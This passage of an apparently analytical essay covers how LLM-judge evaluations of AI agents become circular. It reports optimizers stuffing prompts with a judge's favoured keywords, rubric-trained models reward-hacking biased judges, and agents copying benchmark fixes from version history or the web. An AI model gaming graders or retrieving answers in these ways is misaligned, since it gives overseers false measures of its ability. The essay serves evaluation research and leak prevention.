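|---|---|---|
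| How the judge scores reports | The whole design aims at required facts and citations | 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, a similar system built for another task |
| The judge's prompts | It deletes sentences that fail the judge's own checks | Citation support up 18–20%; required facts per sentence up 11–140% |
| The required facts | They replace the questions it would have written | Share of required facts covered up 44–59% |
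| The prompts and the required facts | Both of the above | 0.97 to 0.99 on all measures |

The first row is the weakest evidence because Crucible and GINGER differ in more than their knowledge of the scoring, while the other rows compare versions of the same system. Knowing the prompts didn't help on every measure, since deleting sentences usually lowered the share of required facts covered.

No ordinary developer would have the exact list of required facts, but some of them are easy to guess. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible generated one of the assessors' questions on its own: how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay a particular plaintiff. Guessing becomes easier when evaluators use a language model to draft the facts and people only to filter them. The same applies to rubrics for agents, and keeping a rubric secret offers little protection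 if a model can predict its contents.

The experiment doesn't show how much better or worse the reports became for readers, because no independent people graded them. The researchers informally compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from the version with the prompts and facts. They couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, but one researcher found the second report's citations more trustworthy. The filter that inflates the citation score may therefore also improve the citations.

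In one TREC 2025 task, filtering with the judge's prompt raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 as measured by that judge, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues take the contrast as proof that their attack on the judge worked. The two tasks used different reports and different measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect from the retry example, since the judge gives all systems nearly the same score once they all filter with it.

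### The co-adaptation argument

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a whole field will come to build its systems with the judge that scores them, without anyone cheating. Researchers first test a judge on existing systems, find that it agrees with people, and declare it reliable. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them. The judge now has to score systems that differ from those used to validate it, and its scores increasingly measure how much access each system has to the judge's signal. Companies and researchers who rely on those scores may adopt worse systems. Dietz calls this process a co-adaptation spiral.

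The main weakness here is that judges are validated on old systems. When an evaluator first measures a judge's agreement with people, nobody has yet tuned agents against that judge. The result is correct for those agents, but the population will change as developers adopt the judge and tune agents against it. Dietz adds that a judge also has a limit that doesn't depend on any overlap. As systems learn to satisfy everything the judge can check, it can no longer distinguish the best ones, even if people still can.

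The best reply is that the gains are often real. Dietz fully concedes this, and the argument depends on it, because developers would have no honest reason to adopt a judge that made their systems worse. If a judge's scores and the true quality both rise, the judge may correctly show that a change helped. But it overstates the gain and becomes unreliable for comparing two systems that have both used it. In the retry example, the judge correctly reports that the agent improved, but it reports a gain of 40 points when the true gain is 25, and it can't rank the two improved agents.

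Some developers avoid the problem by relying less on the automatic score. Dietz and colleagues describe a case study in which the design company Canva has a language model invent documents and search queries with one known right answer. Canva uses the results to reject bad changes to its search engine early, then tests the remaining changes on real users. The search engine contained no language model, so it couldn't have picked up the evaluator's preferences.

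Dietz is sceptical of technical safeguards such as panels of judges, hidden labels and varied prompts, because developers can build these into their systems too. Dietz's claim that human judgement is different, because nobody can install it as a reusable component, is slightly too strong. Developers do train models on people's past verdicts, and such models can learn to exploit people's weaknesses. But developers can't obtain people's verdicts on new work before those people have seen it, so Dietz calls for fresh human checks in each round of evaluation. The spiral is still partly a forecast. The re-ranking simulation shows that widespread adoption would damage the judge's rankings, but not how quickly real developers will adopt judges or how closely their versions will match the evaluator's.

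### Prompts tuned against a judge

Agents that improve themselves depend on a judge during development. In a typical loop, one language model rewrites the agent's prompt, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the software keeps the new prompt if the judge's score goes up. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every such loop assumes a reliable evaluation metric already exists.

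Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports what went wrong in several months of tuning agents with LLM judges, mostly agents that review contracts. In one case, an agent had to explain why a clause broke a rule, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer exploited this by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

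Two other failures began outside the judge. A bug had labelled a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked the agent wrong, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In a prototype that tuned a judge of code quality instead of an agent, the optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. On average, these scores were closer to the human scores than the working judge's had been, with an error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the loop chose the placeholder prompt. Wahi concludes that optimization reinforces a judge's errors rather than averaging them out. An error that would have spoiled one score in an ordinary test instead shaped how the agent developed.

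The obvious remedy, improving the judge, was difficult. The team spent six rounds trying to bring its code judge closer to the reference scores for 54 collections of code. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric failed to raise exact agreement, which started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi reads this as evidence that constraints on the output work better than instructions, but the difference between 46.3% and 51.9% is only three collections (25 versus 28 of 54), which is too small to support much. People had scored only 15 of the collections, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest.

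Wahi proposes demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor". One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent can apply a change, and it must first run fixed mechanical checks, such as whether the new prompt still asks for the same output format. A failed check overrides the reviewer's approval. After applying a change, the coordinating agent reruns the tasks and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. In about 50 rounds, the checks and reruns blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

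These rules would have stopped the empty rubric, but on tasks with free-form answers, an AI judge still determines the pass rate that decides whether a change stays. A prompt stuffed with the judge's favourite keywords would raise that pass rate and survive the final check, unless the reviewing model noticed the trick. Testing on held-out tasks has the same weakness. On the largest set of tasks, one round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. This suggests that the optimizer hadn't memorised the training cases. But the same kind of judge scored both groups, so a trick that worked on one would also have worked on the other. Overfitting to the judge would show up only on a different measure.

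Scoring the same outputs with other judges is a check for circularity that takes little extra work. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a method that uses Llama 3.3 both to guide the search for a better prompt and to score the result, and it acknowledges that this may be circular. The researchers took ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival, and had judges from other model families score the stored answers. Llama had given their method 4.68 and the rival 4.50, and every other judge also scored their method higher. The advantage gained by tuning against a judge is therefore not always limited to that judge's scores.

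The choice of judge may also affect how well a tuned prompt works under a different judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) used an optimizer to tune prompts for answering legal questions against either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Tuning against the strict judge produced narrow prompts that fitted particular cases. When each judge scored the prompts tuned against the other, those tuned against the lenient judge did better. The strict judge sometimes even scored them higher than the prompts tuned against it. The study compared only two judges, so a difference between them other than strictness could be the cause.

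### Training against rubric scores

A developer can also use the judge to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. An answer that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria gets a reward of 0.7. Over hundreds of steps, training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while true quality stalls or falls.

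Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence from human judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the original model graded them. Unlike the model being trained, the grader could see a rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. Then 25 machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal.

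The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the plans' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. So a model can really improve by training on scores from a copy of itself, though the gains were uneven.

| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
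| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The last row matches a blind spot in the grader. During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort efficiency rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the rewards, fell. The two models' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120, and the grader's kept rising. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. Their experts tested only that version, so the study can't show what people would have thought of later ones. The stronger judges weren't a precise substitute for people, since the majority verdict of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of only 0.297.

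Other studies follow training for longer but use stronger AI judges in place of people. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak by step 600. If the training judge had only been too lenient by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. Claude's falling score suggests that the model was learning to satisfy the training judge at the expense of quality, although Claude's own errors could also have changed as the answers did.

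In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model had met the criteria that its training judge newly credited. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of these credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share rejected on medical questions grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many.

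Using a better judge did not fully solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it compared answers using the rubric, but the same kinds of judge preferred the original model on 78.4% when they had no rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid, so the model could raise its score more by adding material than by checking it.

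This seems to contradict the experts' preference for trained research plans. One likely reason for the difference is that Goel and colleagues penalised plans longer than 750 words and had the grader check every part for general faults such as overlooked flaws. They also stopped training early. In Mahmoud's experiment, answers grew much longer as training went on. The judges without a rubric could have biases of their own, but AI judges usually favour long answers, so length bias wouldn't explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

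### When a model discovers the judge's bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward. They took a normal judge's score and added 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: specific words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise for itself. They trained a small Qwen model with each of the four features on two sets of tasks, and recorded the score without the bonus separately.

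The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, it never did so during the experiment, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to show the feature, since training then rewarded quality and the feature together. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the favoured words at step 116 and self-praise at step 478. An evaluator who finds no sign of exploitation early in training therefore can't assume that the judge is safe to use for longer.

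The damage was visible on tests outside training. The original model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Another AI judge could still miss such damage. The model that learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following. But its score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5, on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge had some of the same preferences.

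Several remedies make a judge harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. This raised Claude's average score on science questions late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, but the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. After training with either method, the training judge's score is still not independent evidence of quality.

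Nearly all of these training experiments used single written answers. Developers of agents that use tools have a better option, because software can check part of the result. If a developer trains the airline agent on a judge's scores, comparing the final database with the correct one can still show whether the agent cancels bookings it should have kept. That check stays independent only if the developer doesn't also train on it or on leaked copies of the correct answers.

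For qualities that software can't check, a developer can keep one judge out of training and watch for when its scores stop following the training judge's. But this judge loses some of its independence once the developer uses its scores to make decisions about the model. Goel and colleagues used Claude to choose which version of their model to keep, and Claude was also one of the three judges that scored the final version. The experts influenced neither the training nor the choice of version, so their 70% is the more trustworthy result.

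## Test answers and grading material that reach the agent

An agent can also score well because it has seen the answer, even if it has no connection to the judge. The model may have learned reference answers, rubrics or old solutions in training, or the agent may find them during a trial or have saved them in an earlier one. These routes need different remedies. A model released before a benchmark existed can't have trained on it, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that an agent built on that model can still look up the answers.

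### Answers learned in training

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests it can't see. The bugs and fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

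OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 knew the correct fix and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. One judge rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini needed only a task's identifier to do so. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so the experiment shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised the scores.

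Faulty tests provided another sign of contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so an agent that fixed the bug properly would still fail. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and roughly which software release had introduced it. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

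A simpler check is to withhold everything the agent would need to work out the answer. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose faults in software that runs across many computers, gave GPT-5.4 only the bug reports, with no code, tools or internet. The researchers first removed 54 of the 120 reports because they named the faulty file or function. Correct answers on the other 66 would suggest memorisation, though the model might also guess some correctly.

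### Answers found on the web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), released by the data company Scale AI in August 2025, was the first systematic account of leaks during a trial. The researchers tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 questions written by experts; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved an address containing the benchmark's name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.1% of SimpleQA questions and 2–4% of GPQA questions. The check is crude because it misses copies on other sites and can match unrelated datasets, since "hle" also appears in "athlete".

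On HLE, Perplexity's most thorough agent was about 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the overall HLE score would fall by only about half a point, because the drop affects 3.4% of the questions. Han and colleagues argue that even small leaks matter because OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on HLE. A half-point change wouldn't have reversed that lead, but it could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

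Hugging Face was probably not the only source of test answers. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later copies and discussions of the benchmarks had helped. The date filter relied on information that some pages lack, so it may have let some later pages through and removed some earlier ones.

A suspicious web address also doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and the answer. They mainly tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six sets of medical questions. Only the pages with answers consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, which comes from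 Indian medical entrance exams, it found such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time at the step when it found the page and 79% one step later, counting a missing answer as wrong.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. This looks too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only 3 of the questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The 4% figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no suspicious address appeared (20.8%).

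Leaks can also be common without changing a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Even the 97% may overstate its ability, because the questions have been online for years and may have been in the model's training data.

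The best way to measure a leak's effect is to block it and ask the question again. Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. In a March 2026 correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a team of agents had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the agents still answered 8 of the 11 questions correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. When Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model still answered 5 of 11 flagged questions correctly.

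### Answers in the task's own files

Blocking the web doesn't help if the answer is already on the agent's computer. CAISI discovered that agents had obtained a solution to a hacking challenge in the benchmark Cybench from a configuration file, where somebody had accidentally left it. In coding benchmarks, the usual leak is the project's version history, which records every change to the code. A benchmark built from an old bug has to remove all later changes. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), the public files for SWE-bench Pro can still contain such changes, which an agent can display with an ordinary command.

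Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a maker of coding software, audited SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An AI agent read the transcripts and concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful trials. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the same model downloaded the public project, searched its history for the fix and copied the exact files.

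When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's scores dropped sharply. The 63% alone couldn't have shown this, since an agent may look up a fix that it could have worked out. *Dissecting model behavior* proposes a cleaner test, running the same tasks with and without the later history while keeping the current code identical. The difference in pass rates measures how much the leak contributed.

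In late 2025, CAISI had found successful cheating to be much rarer. On Cybench's 40 tasks, it identified three cases in which GPT-5 found a solution online and one in which o3 did. Models have improved since then, but the two audits also used different benchmarks, so comparing them can't show how much of the increase is due to the models.

A sudden gain on only one benchmark can be a sign that the agent has access to the answers. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes how its model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped while its other scores did not. The cause was a solution in the version history. After removing it, the company found other shortcuts, some of which it couldn't prevent by changing the benchmark. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro for a different reason. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,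 it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Agents may look for grading material as well as answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that agents that misbehaved in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how it was scored.

### Memory kept from earlier trials

Agents that keep notes or files between sessions can have inflated success rates when an evaluator runs the same task several times. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, learns whether it passed, and reuses any solution that worked. Its chance of passing is 50% on the first trial, 75% on the second, 87.5% on the third and 94% on the fourth. The average over the four trials is about 77%, compared with 50% for the same agent without memory.

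An agent's memory can also undo other safeguards. If the agent copied an answer into its notes before the evaluator blocked the source, it could still read the answer when the task is rerun. The transcript of the rerun might show only that the agent opened its notes.

### Why judges miss copied answers

A copied answer is usually correct, so it will pass a judge that compares it with the reference answer, a code check, or a person who sees only the final result. The copying shows up only in the event log, and only if the log records which pages and files the agent opened. Answers learned in training leave no such evidence unless the agent's written reasoning mentions them.

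An AI model can search the logs for leaks, but this is a separate job from grading the work and requires different information. CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its AI reviewers often flagged legitimate solutions until it showed them the intended one. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also gives its reviewer the reference solution. The reviewer assigns a 2 if the agent could reach forbidden material that wasn't enough to pass the task, and a 3 if the material led to a pass. Wang and colleagues tested a reviewer that read the retrieved pages. On one set of questions with human labels, it found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

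Some leaks are visible only across many transcripts. An unusual solution that appears in 50 trials may look harmless in any one of them. The research group DebugML built a tool called Meerkat that searches whole collections of transcripts, and it uncovered widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

### Preventing leaks and what it costs

| Measure | What it guards against | Main cost or weakness |
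|---|---|---|
| Private test items | Training and web leaks | Expensive to write, and outsiders can't check them |
| Canary strings, unique markers for finding test data | Training leaks | Useless if a copy lacks the marker |
| Blocked sources | Web and file leaks | Legitimate information is lost too |
| Logs of retrieved pages | Undetected leaks during trials | Slow to review, and publishing them spreads the answers |
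| Fresh tasks | Training leaks | Constant work, and scores from different dates are harder to compare |
| Memory cleared between trials | Leaks from earlier trials | Misses what an agent gains from experience |

Canary strings let developers find test data and exclude it from training. But Han and colleagues found copies of benchmarks on Hugging Face that lacked the strings, including some where people had removed them. The strings also don't stop an agent from reading a page during a trial.

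How much to block depends on the task. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software. It now runs coding tests offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a policy of banning web access in coding tests, even though some task descriptions link to pages with relevant details. Where the researchers couldn't disable the commands that display version history, they counted any successful trial that used them as a failure. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also fails an agent that looked at the history and found nothing useful. *DistDebug-Bench* instead discards flagged attempts and repeats them until every bug has three clean attempts.

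Blocking is also rarely complete. Anthropic's blocklist for HLE covers whole sites as well as individual papers and forum posts, but Anthropic still has a model review every transcript and people check the ones it flags. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hides the version history in another folder and blocks GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. The paper warns that these fixes may not be comprehensive. An agent that searched the whole disk might still find the hidden folder.

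Logs are a second safeguard. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, now requires full logs for every passing trial on its 2.0 leaderboard and gives a score of 0 if the agent found the solution online.

New tasks help only if their answers are new too. A new benchmark built from bugs that programmers fixed last year has its answers online from the first day. Writing original tasks privately avoids this problem. OpenAI has experts write tasks this way for GDPval, a test of professional work, and trained reviewers grade the results, but the company describes the approach as resource-intensive. Private questions can still leak if evaluators send them to a model whose provider later trains on them.

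Clearing an agent's memory is simple but may change what the evaluator is measuring. If customers will use an agent that learns from past cases, the evaluator can instead let it practise on separate tasks, save its memory, and start every test trial from that saved copy.

### Secret rubrics and reproducible results

Crucible's gains from knowing the required facts are a good reason to keep rubrics secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could identify the faulty coding tests only because they could read them. CAISI notes that public logs let outsiders later assess how the version-history leak had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard.

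A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring method, the judge's exact version and a random sample of tasks with their rubrics and transcripts, and to keep the remaining tasks private until the benchmark is retired. An independent auditor can inspect the private material in the meantime. Because the sample is random, the public and private tasks should be about equally hard, so a much higher score on the public ones suggests contamination. This comparison detects only large effects, because with 100 public and 400 private tasks and a pass rate of about 60%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points.

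A task should state every requirement that its hidden tests check. If a hidden test requires a parameter that the task never mentions, an agent working only from the task description fails and one that has memorized the original fix passes, so the test rewards contamination. CAISI has rewritten its instructions to state the rules it enforces. In one cybersecurity test, for example, agents may download and inspect the target software's code but may not look up analyses of its vulnerability.

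## Scores that become part of the evaluation data

A judge's scores can become part of the data that evaluators use for later tests. Evaluators may use its past verdicts to label examples, choose which tasks to keep in a benchmark, or train the next judge. If they then test the original judge on this data, they are partly comparing it with its own earlier verdicts.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks once each, and half of the trials are truly good. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so it passes 475 of the 500 good trials and 100 of the 500 bad ones. Its verdicts are correct on 875 trials. The table shows what a team would conclude from independent human labels, which we assume are correct, and from three ways of including the judge's verdicts in the data.

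| How the team makes its labels | Trials kept | Wrong labels | Judge's apparent agreement | Apparent pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label every trial independently | 1,000 | 0 | 87.5% | 50% |
| The judge's verdicts become the labels | 1,000 | 125 | 100% | 57.5% |
| People recheck only the trials the judge failed | 1,000 | 100 | 97.5% | 60% |
| The team drops trials where people and the judge disagree | 875 | 0 | 100% | 54% |

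### Verdicts stored as labels

A judge's verdicts can become labels by accident. For example, an engineer might export them to a column named "correct", and a colleague might later find the column with no record of its source. If the colleague tests a copy of the judge against these labels, agreement is 100%. Sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so the Rogan-Gladen formula leaves the pass rate at 57.5%. A perfect judge would agree with only 87.5% of the labels, because it would differ from them wherever the old judge was wrong. The team would therefore keep the old judge. Ian Soboroff warned about this ceiling, where a better judge cannot outscore the one that produced the labels.

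In practice the overlap is only partial. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, using a 2023 TREC search collection in which both people and GPT-4 had graded the results of 82 queries. From a regression on 5,740 scores, they estimated that GPT-4's labels raised two measures of ranking quality, NDCG by 0.207 and MAP by 0.069. Search systems built on GPT gained a further 0.032 on MAP, but their extra 0.018 on NDCG could be due to chance. Systems that combined GPT with T5, an older Google model, lost 0.027 on MAP.

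The labels therefore inflated scores in general much more than they favoured systems related to GPT. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that AI-made labels distort absolute scores more than comparisons between systems. An earlier paper, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), used a language model to write both the queries and the labels, and found little or no bias towards systems based on that model. These results are reassuring about the systems tested, but the UMBRELA simulation showed how much agreement can fall when the systems contain the judge.

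### Labels that people only approve

Developers may recheck only the failures because those are what they want to fix. In the example, people read the 425 trials marked as failed and correct the 25 that were good. This raises the number of correct labels from 875 to 900, but it moves the apparent pass rate further from the truth, from 57.5% to 60%, because every correction changes a fail to a pass. The judge's specificity also appears perfect, because nobody has checked its 100 false passes.

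Reviewing every trial doesn't solve the problem if the reviewers can see the judge's verdicts, since people tend to accept an AI's suggestions. Suppose the judge makes 125 errors in 1,000 trials, and reviewers overturn 50 of them and none of its correct verdicts. The labels still contain 75 errors, and agreement between the judge and the labels is 95%. Agreement would be 87.5% if the reviewers caught every error and 100% if they approved every verdict. High agreement after a review may therefore mean that the judge is good or that the reviewers were careless.

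Dietz and colleagues suggest in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that evaluators tell the two apart by planting wrong labels among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss 60 of 100 planted errors, their approval of the other labels is weak evidence that those labels are correct. A high catch rate is less conclusive, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the judge's own.

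The same problem arises when a language model drafts the facts that a good report must contain and people filter the list. A reviewer can easily delete a bad fact, but noticing a missing one requires knowing the subject. The facts that remain also still come from a model, which makes them easier to guess, as Dietz and colleagues noted in the Crucible study. The essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends lists of required facts as a safeguard against circularity, but only if AI didn't write them.

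*DoGMaTiQ* tested AI-written facts that no human had filtered. A language model summarised the documents retrieved for each topic and turned the summaries into questions and answers. Software merged duplicates, and a classifier trained partly on human-written facts selected 20 for each topic. AutoARGUE, the judge from the Crucible study, then used these facts to score 59 systems on 16 topics from TREC 2025.

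The ranking based on facts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Kendall's tau of 0.734 with the ranking based on human-written facts, compared with only 0.319 when Llama wrote the facts. Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible's approach with Llama, so Llama drafted both their lists of facts and the evaluator's. These ten stood out by scoring far higher with Llama's facts than with the human-written ones.

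The paper attributes most of the drop to circularity, which is plausible but not proven. Nobody ran Crucible with Claude to see whether changing the model would change which scores were inflated. Llama's facts were also less tailored to each user's request. When people did all the scoring, including matching the facts to the reports, the rankings from Llama's and Claude's facts agreed with theirs equally well (tau = 0.505 for both). Claude's facts did better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.383 against 0.287).

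The same study also contains the best evidence for AI-written facts. Human-written facts, matched to reports by the same software, reached a tau of only 0.578 against fully manual scoring, so replacing them with Claude's lowered tau by just 0.07. Agreement also held up among stronger systems, with a tau of 0.748 between Claude's facts and the human-written ones for the 12 runs that teams had marked as their highest priority. *DoGMaTiQ* also cites a tau of 0.87 between manual judgements and AutoNuggetizer, an automatic method used at TREC 2024.

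Human assessors need to read many documents to write the facts for a single topic, so AI can cover far more topics for the same money. A wider test with slightly worse facts may well rank systems better than a narrow one with perfect facts. But the evidence comes from search and report writing, so it doesn't show whether AI-written success criteria would work as well for agents that change a database.

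### Choosing trials and tasks by their scores

A team can also distort the data without changing any labels, by choosing which trials to keep. In the last row of the table, people and the judge disagree on 125 trials, and the team drops these as ambiguous, which removes every error the judge made. Some trials do support both verdicts, but labellers can mark those without seeing the judge's verdict.

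It also disadvantages any other judge. Suppose a second judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first but makes its mistakes independently. It would agree with the human labels on about 771 of the 875 remaining trials, or 88%. The first judge agrees on all of them, so it would appear 12 points better even though the two are equally good.

Companies that monitor agents in production may send people only the trials that a judge flagged. In this example, reviewers would read the 425 flagged trials and confirm 400 as failures, so the judge would appear to be right 94% of the time. They would never see the 100 false passes. If the flagged trials then became the next test set, a new judge that could catch those false passes would get no credit.

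Selecting tasks by score can make an unchanged agent appear to improve. Suppose the team keeps the 425 tasks the judge marked as failed as a "hard" test set. If all tasks are equally difficult, the same agent would pass 57.5% of them on a second attempt, up from zero. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the jump would be smaller, but some of the gain would still be due to chance. The team can avoid this mistake by running both the old and the new agent afresh on the selected tasks.

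Used carefully, past scores can reduce the number of questions a benchmark needs. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 574 earlier runs to shorten the benchmark of a data analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The best method chose questions adaptively. With 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run, its estimates were off by an average of 1.03 percentage points. The version deployed instead used fixed subsets balanced by difficulty, which were simpler to operate and also worked for five other families of agents. But the shortened versions were designed to match the score on the full benchmark, so they would also reproduce any errors in its grading.

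### New judges that learn from old verdicts

When a team replaces its judge, the old verdicts may end up in the new judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an "earlier score" drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. This lowered the average score from seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it scored at 4 or above fell by 22 percentage points. Since every earlier score was below 4, the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the new scores.

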